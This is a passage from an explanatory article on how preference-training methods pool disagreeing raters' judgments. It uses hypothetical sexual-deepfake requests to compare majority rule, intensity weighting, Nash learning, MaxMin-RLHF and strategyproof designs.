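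Raters also differ in consistency, and less consistent raters have less influence because more of their choices cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that these raters tended to judge prompts less harmful. If FINDING's supporters of compliance had a *b* of 0.5 and its opponents a *b* of 2, support for compliance would fall to 43%. If these values were swapped, it would rise to 56%. We also don't know that errors follow this formula. A rater who misreads a prompt or always clicks the left-hand output makes mistakes unrelated to how much they care.

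### How much average utility pooling can lose

Even if the formula is exactly right, a developer can't tell from the pooled choices which option has the highest average score. At *b* = 1, 100 indifferent raters would choose compliance half the time. A group in which 32 raters score it at −10 and 68 score it at +1 would choose it at the same rate, to within half a percentage point. Refusal would be far better on average for the second group, but the reward model would receive practically the same data from both. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Pooled training gets the order right if disagreement and noise affect every output in the same way, but this is unlikely for sexual deepfakes, because people disagree much more about complying than about refusing.

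Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large the resulting loss can be. They define distortion as

distortion = highest achievable average utility ÷ average utility that the method achieves

in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. FINDING shows what the ratio means. Suppose we take the scores at face value and each rater gets zero utility from the option they like less. Refusal then has a total utility of 240 and compliance 160. A model that complies therefore falls short by a factor of 1.5. The average covers only the people whose preferences the developer collects, so harm to the depicted person counts only to the extent that raters care about it.

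In the general analysis, utilities run from 0 to 1, each rater makes one choice, and *B* measures how sharply raters choose on that scale. Because ten points in the test requests correspond to the full range from 0 to 1, *b* = 1 is the same as *B* = 10. Gölz and colleagues proved that with enough possible outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(*B*/2) × (1 + e^(−*B*)) / (1 − e^(−*B*))

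This is about 2.5 when *b* is 0.5, 5 when *b* is 1 and 10 when *b* is 2. It approaches 1 as choices become noisier. More careful raters can make the worst case worse because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel.

The proof constructs a population whose choices don't distinguish the output with the highest average utility from the rest. Suppose *B* is 10 and 16.5% of people value one output at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 83.5% value that output at 0 and every other output at 0.04. The minority's strong preference exactly balances the majority's weak one, so every comparison between two outputs splits 50–50. The special output has an average utility of 0.165 and the others about 0.033, but no method can identify it except by luck. If the special output were a refusal, the comparisons could fail to show that a deepfake would devastate a small group, because many other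 people slightly prefer compliance.

These worst cases do not predict what happens with typical ratings. They also depend on each rater revealing little about their preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each rater instead of one can be enough to identify the different types of rater.

Standard pooled training can do worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues found that, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, its distortion is at least about *B* when choices are sharp, which is twice the minimum. It never exceeds the square of the minimum. With a penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with *B*.

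The exponential case involves three outputs. Almost all the comparisons are against one popular output, but the starting model hardly ever produces it, so training can't make it common. That leaves the other two. Most people get a small benefit from one, and a tiny minority values the other highly. Both usually lose to the popular output, but the minority's favourite loses slightly less often, so it gets the higher score and the model produces it nearly every time. This time, pooling gives a small group with strong feelings far too much influence.

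*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, 2026) showed that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch between the outputs raters compare and those the starting model produces. In a version of RLHF that limits extreme reward scores, distortion is within a constant factor of the minimum when there is no mismatch, and a moderate mismatch causes a moderate loss. This is a good reason to collect ratings on outputs from the model the developer is about to train, although doing so does not remove the minimum loss that applies to every method.

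### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Some alternatives don't give each output a single score. Nash learning from human feedback, for example, treats training as a game in which two models each produce an output and the model whose output raters prefer wins. It aims for a model that no rival can beat more than half the time. For a single prompt with a fixed list of outputs and no penalty for drift, the solution is a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for the outputs that no other set beats on average.

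Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves exactly the minimum possible distortion, with or without the penalty and whichever pairs raters compare. Raters can't prefer any other model to the one it produces more than half the time, including the model with the highest average utility, and this limits how much lower the Nash model's average utility can be.

If one output beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the example with two kinds of refusal, a Nash-trained model would comply, because 55% of raters prefer compliance to each alternative. Adding the bare refusal or exact copies of any response doesn't change the result, though near-copies can. With only two options, Nash learning favours the same one as ordinary pooled training, so the model would still refuse FINDING at a *b* of 1 and comply at a *b* of 2.

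The methods differ most when majorities form a cycle. Mishra gives an example in which 30% of raters rank three outputs in the order A, B, C, another 45% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. A then beats B by 55 to 45, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 70 to 30. Whichever output the developer chooses, most raters would prefer a different one. Borda count selects B. The maximal lottery selects A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%.

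Cycles also explain why May's theorem doesn't extend to longer lists of options. Mishra applies a result by the economist Kenneth Arrow to preference training. Arrow proved that with three or more outputs, a rule must follow one person's preferences if it always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two outputs using only people's preferences between those two. Borda count doesn't meet the last condition, which is why a bare refusal could change the order of the other two responses, and maximal lotteries don't always produce a consistent ranking.

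A lottery seems a fair way to settle a cycle among, say, three styles of poem, but it is harder to defend if one of the outputs is a sexual image of a real person.

Nash learning's guarantee also covers only the average over everyone, not each subgroup, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. A model could therefore come close to the best achievable average while doing much worse for women than the best policy for women would. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth's method achieves the minimum distortion for every group the developer names in advance, including overlapping groups, but only by allowing the model to respond differently to different people.

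## Intensity-weighted rules

Majority rule gives a rater who finds a request appalling the same influence as one who is mildly in favour of it. Under an intensity-weighted rule, the developer adds up the raters' scores *u*ᵢ for compliance against refusal, and the model complies if

Σ *u*ᵢ > 0

| Request | Scores for refusal | Scores for compliance | Total | Intensity-weighted result | Majority result |
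|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAKING | −726 | +18 | −708 | Refuse | Refuse |
| FINDING | −240 | +160 | −80 | Refuse | Comply |
| FICTION | −270 | +210 | −60 | Refuse | Comply |
| PARODY | −120 | +160 | +40 | Comply | Comply |

The result for FINDING still depends on who the raters are, but the threshold moves. Women's scores average −3.2 and men's +1.6, so if women make up a share *w* of the raters, the overall average is

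−3.2*w* + 1.6(1 − *w*) = 1.6 − 4.8*w*

The intensity-weighted score is negative once women exceed one third of the raters, but refusal wins a majority vote only once they exceed two thirds. Between those shares, the model refuses to help people find sexual deepfakes under the intensity-weighted rule and helps them under majority vote.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, reconstruct it from three assumptions:

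- Each person's evaluation of risky options follows expected utility theory, so a gamble is worth the average of its possible outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities.
- The overall moral evaluation follows expected utility theory too.
- If an option is at least as good for everyone as another, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the Pareto principle.

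Harsanyi proved that the overall value must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. To see why, suppose that a policy on deepfakes would give a woman utility *a* and a user utility *s*, on scales where 0 is each person's worst outcome. Now compare two coin tosses. In one, both people get what the policy would give them or both get their worst outcome. In the other, the coin picks one of them to get what the policy would give, and the other gets the worst outcome. Each person faces the same even chance in both cases, so by the Pareto principle the two gambles are equally good. If *V* is the overall value,

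½*V*(*a*, *s*) + ½*V*(0, 0) = ½*V*(*a*, 0) + ½*V*(0, *s*)

Setting *V*(0, 0) to zero leaves *V*(*a*, *s*) = *V*(*a*, 0) + *V*(0, *s*), so the value splits into one part for each person. When only one person's outcome varies, the overall evaluation has to follow that person's own, which makes each part a constant times their utility:

*V*(*a*, *s*) = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*s*

Anyone who cares about equality can object to the comparison of the coin tosses, because in one the two people do well or badly together, while in the other somebody always gets their worst outcome. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers therefore accept the Pareto principle only when outcomes are certain.

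The theorem also does not determine the weights. Equal weights require a further principle of impartiality, that it does not matter who has which level of well-being. This principle makes sense only if we can compare well-being between people. Without impartiality, a developer could give women's scores less than half the weight of men's, reverse the verdict on FINDING and still satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions.

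The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem need not measure well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with ten units and another with none have a total of about 3.2. Adding utilities favours the equal outcome, although total well-being is the same. Fleurbaey and Mongin's *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2015) defends Harsanyi by starting from an independent utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes. It shows that anyone who accepts his conditions must evaluate outcomes by a weighted version of that utilitarian sum.

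Even if Harsanyi was right, his theorem gives only indirect support for adding up raters' scores. His utilities come from choices between gambles. In his sense, a score of −6 would be twice as bad as −3 if the rater were indifferent between a certain −3 and an even chance of −6 or 0. Developers don't ask raters about such gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also interpret the theorem as about what is good for each person, whereas a rater judging a deepfake request is mostly judging what happens to someone else.

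### Intense minorities in democratic theory

Political scientists reached the same issue by asking when majority rule becomes unfair. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl called it the intensity problem. According to Hill's *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (2022), Dahl thought the crucial problem arose when a minority cares far more about its option than the majority does about the alternative. Dahl also attributed the American Civil War to intense preferences about the future of the country's western lands.

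*The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) describes two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four people hardly care, while the fourth is exhausted and wants only to sit and talk. Some theorists find it obvious that he should get his way. Kendall and Carey reject the general principle that preferences should win "just because they are intense", and point out that Dahl defended his exception to majority rule on grounds of stability and gave no ethical reason. Their own concern is that a political system needs the cooperation of people who feel strongly.

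Stability is a poor reason to weight intensity when training an AI model. Women who fear deepfakes can't threaten to secede, and a developer could ignore them without making its model any less stable. The case for giving them more influence has to be that they have more at stake.

Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, make that case with a town voting on a park. If 10,000 residents value the park at $100 each and 11,000 would each lose $2, the majority blocks it and the town forgoes a net benefit of $978,000. They add that taking turns at winning doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each decision benefits two groups by 100 each and harms a third by 300. If each group loses once in three decisions, every group ends up 100 worse off. So even if women who lose a vote on deepfakes later win votes on other subjects, everyone may end up worse off than if the developer had accounted for intensity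 each time.

The park example works because residents report benefits and harms to themselves. FINDING resembles it to the extent that women give severe scores because they fear becoming victims. In FICTION, by contrast, the 30 objectors would never have to read the scene.

### Disapproval and concentrated harm

FICTION is an awkward case for the intensity-weighted rule, which lets uninvolved people block a harmless request. No real person appears in the scene and 70 raters favour compliance, but the objectors' ratings of −9 outweigh theirs. The model refuses once raters from the objecting country make up a quarter of the total, compared with half under majority rule. More generally, the rule gives people who strongly disapprove of many things extra influence over all of them.

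In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that adding up people's expressed preferences may not track their welfare or what is morally acceptable. They also criticise developers for mistaking judgements about a particular standard for all-things-considered preferences. A rater's −9 on FICTION might mean "this breaks the norms I live by", which is evidence of the rater's norms but not that the scene injures anybody. A developer could exclude preferences about other people's lives, as some rights-based rules do, but would then no longer count all the intensity that raters report.

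In PARODY, the rule has the opposite fault. Eighty raters who find a sexual image of the politician mildly amusing contribute +160, which outweighs the 20 objectors' −120. The politician isn't a rater, but adding a score of −10 on the politician's behalf only reduces the total from +40 to +30. The scale stops at −10, so five people at +2 cancel out the worst harm anyone can report. The politician's score would have to be below −40 to change the verdict.

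An open-ended scale, like the sums of money in the survey by Jiang and colleagues, would allow such a score. But it wouldn't remove the difficulty, because enough small pleasures can outweigh any finite harm. If 1,000 raters had the same mix of views, the total before adding the politician's score would be +400.

The verdict also depends on how popular the politician is. If slightly more than a quarter of the raters objected at −6 and the rest stayed at +2, the model would refuse. If two politicians suffered equally from the same kind of image, the rule could protect only the one more raters liked.

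### Capping and compressing scores

A developer could try to reduce the influence of extreme scores by capping them, or by taking the square root of each score's size and keeping its sign. With square roots, a −9 counts as −3 and a +4 as +2.

| Method | MAKING | FINDING | FICTION | PARODY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −708 | −80 | −60 | +40 |
| Negative scores capped at −6 | −522 | −80 | +30 | +40 |
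| Square roots | −242 | −13.5 | +31 | +64 |
| Majority margin (votes to comply minus votes to refuse) | −80 | +10 | +40 | +60 |

Both modifications allow FICTION while still refusing FINDING, which seems an improvement. But the cap is arbitrary, and a cap of −8 would have left FICTION at −30. Neither helps with PARODY, where taking square roots makes compliance win by more.

These methods lie between the plain sum and a majority vote. A developer can raise the size of each score to a power *a*, where *a* = 1 gives the plain sum, *a* = ½ gives square roots and *a* = 0 gives every rater one vote. FICTION changes to compliance when *a* falls below about 0.77, and FINDING does the same below about 0.28. PARODY changes to refusal only when *a* rises above about 1.26, a power that magnifies strong scores instead of compressing them. No single power therefore makes the model both write the fiction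 and refuse the parody.

This is because PARODY's scores are exactly two thirds the size of FICTION's, and it has ten fewer objectors. By these numbers alone, FICTION has the stronger case for refusal. PARODY is worse because it depicts a real person, which the scores don't reflect.

A developer could still contrive a formula that produces more attractive verdicts. Capping negative scores at −6 and ignoring scores between −2 and +2 would make the model write the fiction and refuse the other three requests. But the developer would then be choosing the formula to fit answers they had already reached for other reasons.

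Compression can work against giving priority to people who are badly off, though the two can look alike because Sen's example also uses square roots. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that priority for the worse off comes from a concave function of well-being, whose slope flattens as well-being rises, so a large loss counts for more than several small losses with the same total. Taking square roots of negative scores while keeping the sign has the opposite effect, so a large negative score counts for less than several small ones with the same total.

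Suppose we treat each score *u* as a level of well-being, with refusal at zero for everyone, and replace it with 1 − e^(−*u*/10). FICTION's total becomes −25.6 and PARODY's −1.9, so the model refuses both. The transformation gives more weight to severe harm in PARODY, but also to severe disapproval in FICTION.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer can choose the option under which the worst-off group does best, instead of adding up everyone's scores. If refusal counts as zero for everyone, complying with FINDING averages −3.2 for women and +1.6 for men. Women are the worst-off group under compliance, and refusal would raise their score to zero, so the model refuses. The training method MaxMin-RLHF uses this principle.

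The choice of zero point affects this rule, although it makes no difference when a developer adds up scores. If compliance counted as zero instead, refusal would give men −1.6 and women +3.2. Men would then be worse off under refusal than either group is under compliance, so the rule would favour compliance. A developer can avoid this by comparing how much each group loses when it doesn't get its preferred option. Women lose 3.2 on average if the model complies and men lose 1.6 if it refuses, so refusal minimises the larger loss wherever the zero is.

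One advantage of this rule is that the balance of raters no longer matters. Men could outnumber women by nine to one, and the model would still refuse FINDING as long as there were enough women to estimate their average accurately. The drawback is that any small group with a strong enough objection gets a veto. FICTION's objectors average −9 and everyone else +3, so the model would refuse even if the objectors were 1% of the raters.

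The outcome also depends greatly on how the developer divides people into groups. If PARODY's objectors include equal numbers of men and women, both sexes average +0.4 and the model complies. If depicted people count as a group of their own, the model refuses because of the politician's −10. If each rater is a separate group, the model refuses all four requests, because in each case the strongest objector would lose more than any supporter.

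### Exaggeration

Counting intensity gives people a reason to overstate it. Posner and Weyl describe Spartan assemblies that decided by acclamation, so a small group could win by shouting louder, whether or not its members cared more.

In FINDING, the total would rise from −80 to +1 if only nine of the 20 women at +1 claimed to be at +10. If all raters exaggerate as much as the scale allows, an intensity-weighted rule becomes a majority vote. Here, the total would be 55 × 10 − 45 × 10 = +100, and the model would comply.

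A single rater rarely changes the result among 100, but real datasets often have only a few ratings for each comparison. Suppose three raters score FINDING at −6, +1 and +4. The total is −1, so the model refuses. If the third rater claims +6, the total becomes +1 and the model complies, which the rater values at 4. An and Du describe methods that measure this incentive as regret, the most a person could gain by misreporting:

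regret = best result from any report − result from an honest report

Here the third rater's regret is 4. For complicated training methods, a computer has to search for the best misreport, and An and Du warn that a weak search can make a method look safer than it is.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that one strategic rater can make the result of a training method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, the rater disagrees strongly with everyone else and overstates a preference about an output feature that nobody cares about. Because the others express no view on this feature, the false preference dominates the choice of output. They also showed that MaxMin-RLHF can be manipulated. In FINDING, if the 35 men at +4 all claimed +10, men's average would rise to +5.8, and refusal would appear to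 impose the larger loss.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average welfare. The proof uses a classic voting result, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Majority rule between complying and refusing is strategyproof because it has only two options, but a language model can respond in many more ways.

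Their remedy is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median for each feature of the outputs, with an allowance for uncertainty. Under further assumptions, this nearly removes the incentive to misreport and approaches the best average welfare as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. A median is hard to manipulate because making an extreme score more extreme doesn't change it. For the same reason, it ignores much of the intensity of raters' judgments. The median scores for MAKING, FINDING, FICTION and PARODY are −7, +1, +3 and +2, which produce the same verdicts as majority rule.

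### Quadratic voting and fixed budgets

Another way to discourage exaggeration is to make strong claims expensive. Under quadratic voting, which Posner and Weyl propose for politics, people buy as many votes as they like, and the price in dollars is the square of the number of votes. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100. The system then divides the money equally among the voters.

The square matters because it makes each additional vote more expensive than the one before. Suppose someone with a preference of strength |*u*| thinks an extra vote has a probability *q* of changing the result. The vote is then worth *q*|*u*| to them. Since *v* votes cost *v*², an extra one costs about 2*v*, and they stop buying when

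*v* = *q*|*u*| / 2

If everyone has the same estimate of *q* and values money equally, they buy votes in proportion to their true strength of preference, and the vote total has the same sign as the sum of honestly reported scores. If every vote had the same price, anyone who valued a vote above that price would keep buying.

In practice, people value money differently, so richer people would have more influence, although Posner and Weyl argue that quadratic voting would still produce fairer results than existing systems. A further objection in the case of sexual deepfakes is that a woman would have to pay to stop a model from helping people abuse her, and she might well think she shouldn't have to.

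A developer could replace money with a fixed budget of credits. Suppose each rater gets 100 credits to spend on the four test requests, again at the square of the number of votes. A rater who thought each vote equally likely to matter would give request *j* a number of votes equal to

*v*ⱼ = 10*u*ⱼ / √(Σ*u*²)

where the sum covers that rater's scores for all four requests. Someone with scores of −9, −6, −3 and −2 would cast about 7.9, 5.3, 2.6 and 1.8 votes for refusal. Someone who felt only a third as strongly about every request would cast exactly the same votes. A fixed budget therefore limits exaggeration by rescaling everyone's scores to the same total size, so it has the same drawbacks as other forms of rescaling.

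Hill mentions a simpler scheme, Alessandra Casella's storable votes, in which committee members save votes from proposals they care little about and use them on ones they care about more. Hill's own model concerns ordinary elections, where people show how much they care by protesting, donating or campaigning. Candidates who see these efforts sometimes side with an intense minority, and this can raise total welfare even after subtracting the burden of the effort.

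A developer could similarly give extra weight to people who take the trouble to complain, but the Bangladeshi student who avoided the police for fear of publicity probably wouldn't complain to an AI company either. A determined campaign also doesn't prove that a group has more at stake. Ray, Eliaz and Razin (2007) modelled groups whose members can push for an option or stay neutral, and found that in large enough groups, a minority can push so much harder that it more than makes up for its smaller numbers.

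### Strength of preference in training

A developer who wants to use ratings such as "slightly better" has to turn them into numbers. These enter training through the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. If *d* is the reward model's score for the chosen output minus its score for the rejected one, the ordinary loss for a comparison is −log σ(*d*), where σ(*d*) is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the rater's choice. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common ways to add strength:

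- A margin *m* changes the loss to −log σ(*d* − *m*), so training pushes for a wider gap when the rater's preference is stronger. Meta tried this for *Llama 2* (2023), with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better or unsure". It also tried a smaller set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.
- A scaled loss, −*m* log σ(*d*), counts a strong preference as if several raters had expressed it. NVIDIA used weights of 3, 2 and 1.
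- Soft labels treat a strong preference as a more certain one. "Significantly better" might become a 95% probability that the chosen output is better, "better" 85% and "slightly better" 75%.

These methods produce different results on FINDING. Suppose raters say "significantly better" for scores of 6 or more in either direction, "better" for 3 to 5 and "slightly better" for 1 or 2. The last column again assumes that the starting model is equally likely to comply or refuse and that the penalty β is 0.1.

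| Method | Reward gap in favour of compliance | How often the model complies |
|---|---|---|
| No strength information | +0.20 | 88% |
| Small margins | +0.13 | 79% |
| Large margins | +0.33 | 97% |
| Soft labels | −0.06 | 35% |
| Scaled loss | −0.29 | 5% |

The scaled loss is an intensity-weighted rule. Supporters of compliance have a total weight of 20 × 1 + 35 × 2 = 90 and opponents have 30 × 3 + 15 × 2 = 120, so the fitted gap is log(90/120), which is negative and goes against compliance. On FICTION, the same method favors compliance because a rating scale with only three strengths works like a cap, turning the objectors' −9 into a weight of 3 and the supporters' +3 into a weight of 2.

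Margins behave much more like a majority vote. Each comparison pushes the gap towards the rater's choice with a force of σ(*m* − *d*), which cannot exceed 1. When the gap is zero, the force is 0.5 without a margin and 0.95 with a margin of 3, so even the strongest preference counts less than twice as much as one with no margin. The large margins make compliance win by more in FINDING because they move nearly everyone's influence towards the same maximum.

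In Meta's tests on helpfulness ratings, margins made the reward model more accurate on pairs where one output was clearly better. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin because of diminishing gains. That is a sensible reason if the goal is to predict which output raters prefer, but it doesn't settle how much influence a minority with strong views should have.

Afsharrad and colleagues replace hand-picked margins with thresholds that the reward model learns from the ratings. A gap above the highest threshold makes the strongest rating the most likely. On 448 test examples, their method predicted the rating to within one step 72.5% of the time, while older methods with thresholds added afterwards did so less than half the time. Their method had the best safety score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, in only two of six comparisons.

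Their method also worked well when they shifted ratings by one step, because the thresholds adjusted. But it uses the same thresholds for everyone, so if women and men meant different things by "significantly better", it would treat this as a difference in their preferences. It also assumes that each pair of outputs has one true gap and that disagreement is random variation around it, which describes FINDING poorly.

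Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid numerical ratings by asking which of two preferences is stronger. If someone prefers refusing MAKING to complying more strongly than they prefer refusing FINDING, the gap for MAKING should be larger:

*r*(refuse MAKING) − *r*(comply with MAKING) > *r*(refuse FINDING) − *r*(comply with FINDING)

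Asking people which of two preferences is stronger still works when both are extremely strong, unlike a rating scale. In experiments with preferences derived from AI models' scores, one version of this method was about eight percentage points more accurate than the best alternative at predicting which output was better. Chittepu and colleagues had to cap the margins to keep training stable, so this method too limits how much an extreme preference can count. A woman's comparisons of her own preferences also don't show whether they are stronger than a man's.

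*ResponseRank* (2025) infers preference strength from signals such as how quickly raters answer or how many of them agree. On a large set of real ratings, agreement worked well but response times were of little use, probably because the rating task was complicated. Agreement can't measure intensity here, though, because a 55–45 split on FINDING would look like a weak preference even though 30 women score it at −6.

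Weak preferences are also hard to measure reliably. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same output only 68% of the time. Answers of "slightly better" were especially inconsistent, so the researchers tested models only on pairs that raters had called "much better". Dropping weak preferences may do little harm when studying how chatbots use memories of earlier conversations, but in PARODY it would remove all 80 supporters of compliance and leave only the 20 people who object.

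## What happens to models when the aggregation method changes

Several researchers have trained models on the same ratings combined in different ways. The most relevant experiments concern gender-related chatbot answers, sexist comments and hate speech. None of the experiments used sexual deepfakes, so they show how sensitive models are to the aggregation method but not how a model would treat the four test requests.

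### Five ways to handle disagreement

Ali and colleagues made the most direct comparison in their study of American and German raters. Each participant rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings, including 5,475 for toxicity, meaning rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on particular groups. An AI model without safety filters wrote the answers, sometimes after being told to respond as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers.

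The researchers used DPO to train seven fairly small open models, then measured how much the toxicity of their outputs fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | What it does with the ratings of an answer | Toxicity ratings left | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Keeps each one separately | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Averaging | Takes the mean, rounded to the nearest step on the scale | 1,761 | 0.229 |
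| Majority vote | Takes the most common rating and breaks ties at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rater | Keeps a single rating | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Full consensus | Drops the answer unless all its raters agreed | About 260 | 0.039 |

The last count is an estimate from the overall disagreement rate of 85.3%.

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority vote did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But keeping all ratings also left three times as many to train on as majority vote did, while full consensus left very few. Comparing averaging with majority vote is a fairer test because both leave one rating per answer, and averaging still reduced toxicity by 45% more.

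Even this comparison puts majority voting at a disadvantage, because with five possible ratings and about three raters, there is often no majority. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 5, the method picks one at random, which probably explains why it did little better than keeping a single rater. Three people choosing between complying and refusing can't tie, so a majority vote on FINDING would discard less information than it did here. The 45% is therefore a poor guide to what developers lose by taking the majority's choice between two outputs.

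Keeping ratings separate may help even when it doesn't add training examples. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained models to recognise everyday objects and animals in images, including some that people had labelled differently. They kept the size of the dataset fixed and showed the model one person's label at a time. This worked better than training on the proportions of people who chose each label when each image had only a few labels, and equally well when each had many.

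Ali and colleagues also compared rating scales with different levels of detail. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for binary ones. The binary scale left out neutral ratings, so it provided fewer examples as well as less detail. The three-point scale kept every rating and did only 0.017 worse than the five-point scale. This suggests that recording how strongly raters feel helps training somewhat, but less than the gap between five-point and binary ratings implies.

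### Training on women's or men's ratings

Men rated the answers "18% less toxic" than women did, in the paper's words. The figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, so it doesn't mean men's scores were 18% lower. If half of women put an answer above some level of toxicity, about 45% of men would do the same. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly, but a comparison of two Western countries is weak evidence about the larger international differences found elsewhere.

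Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and from men. Training on women's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.035 more than training on men's. This is some evidence that women and men differed in more than how they used the scale, because DPO uses only the order of the answers. If women had scored every answer half a point higher than men did, the two models should have been the same.

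Replacing majority vote with averaging changed toxicity by 0.071, twice as much as replacing men's ratings with women's. The training algorithm mattered even more. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, an alternative, reduced it by only 0.020. A developer who recruits equal numbers of men and women but ignores the aggregation method and training algorithm could therefore miss larger influences on the model.

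The raters' sex could matter more for deepfakes than it did in this study, where women and men disagreed only slightly and agreement was no higher among women than among men. Men's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 18% lower than women's in this study, while in FINDING their odds of preferring refusal are 71% lower. Switching the training data from one sex's ratings to the other's would reverse the majority's verdict on FINDING.

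*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) trained a separate model for each group of raters, including women and men, on that group's majority verdict about the safety of chatbot conversations. Rules that only one group's model had learned tended to apply to the conversations on which the groups disagreed. The researchers do not claim that identity causes these differences. Using each group's majority verdict also hides disagreement within the group. On FINDING, 40% of women and 30% of men disagree with their own group's majority.

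### What a toxicity score measures

Ali and colleagues used an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to score toxicity. Two experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the model 85% of the time. This supports using its scores as a rough measure, but an AI judge can have a consistent bias that the average agreement rate does not show.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) found such a slant in tests of models on Arabic YouTube comments. GPT-5.6 Terra and smaller models trained for the task had fairly similar overall scores but made different mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra too often labeled religious advice about modesty as sexist, even when given the definition the human raters had used. The smaller models missed implicit sexism. If an AI judge has a slant like this, the aggregation method that scores best may just be the one whose labels best match the judge's.

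Low toxicity also doesn't make a decision fair. A polite, well-organised answer to FINDING could score near zero while helping the user find abusive images. A model that refused everything would score low too. The experiment did not test whether models complied with harmful requests, or whether women and men found the results acceptable.

The choice of models limits the conclusions further. All seven were versions without the usual safety training, so they had more room to become less toxic than a commercial chatbot would. Two of them scored about 24% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, roughly the same as guessing.

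### Training for the worst-off group

An earlier paper, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), tested the principle of protecting the worst-off group. It first measured how well an ordinary reward model predicts the preferences of two groups as one becomes outnumbered. GPT-4 simulated the raters, whose preferences concerned style rather than harm.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
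|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

Most of the damage had occurred by the time one group was twice as large as the other. Below 50% accuracy, the reward model predicted the minority's choices worse than a coin toss would, because it had learned preferences the minority did not share.

MaxMin-RLHF instead sorts raters into groups by their choices. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats. In this experiment, every rater was in the right group after four rounds. At each step of the final training, the method finds the group the language model currently serves worst and trains the model towards that group's reward.

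When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, outputs from ordinary training beat the starting model's only about 45% of the time by the minority's standards. MaxMin-RLHF raised this to between 56% and 60% across three tests. The majority did no worse, with win rates of 54% to 58% under both methods. Each test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 judged the outputs.

This success probably depended on the groups' preferences being compatible. In a smaller test, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A review can be both, but a model can't both comply with FINDING and refuse it. Suppose the method sorted FINDING's raters into those who always choose refusal and those who always choose compliance. Choices alone would not reveal that the first camp feels more strongly, so the two reward models would show equally large gaps, *g*, in opposite directions.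 If each model's two scores average zero and the language model complies with probability *p*, the camps receive

*g*(*p* − ½) and *g*(½ − *p*)

The lower of these is highest when *p* is one half, so the model would help with half of the requests, chosen at random, and would not reliably protect anyone.

*MPO* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as unstable to train and computationally demanding, since it needs several reward models, and proposes combining models after training, which takes less computation. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, trained a small model to predict how people in different countries answer opinion surveys. They combined the countries' rewards by taking the lowest, the highest, the average or an adaptive weighting that favours countries the model has served badly. The differences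 were often small, and training on the lowest reward did not always leave the worst-served country better off. In one ranking task, that country scored 0.44 when the model trained on the lowest reward and 0.47 when it trained on the average.

### Choosing a jury

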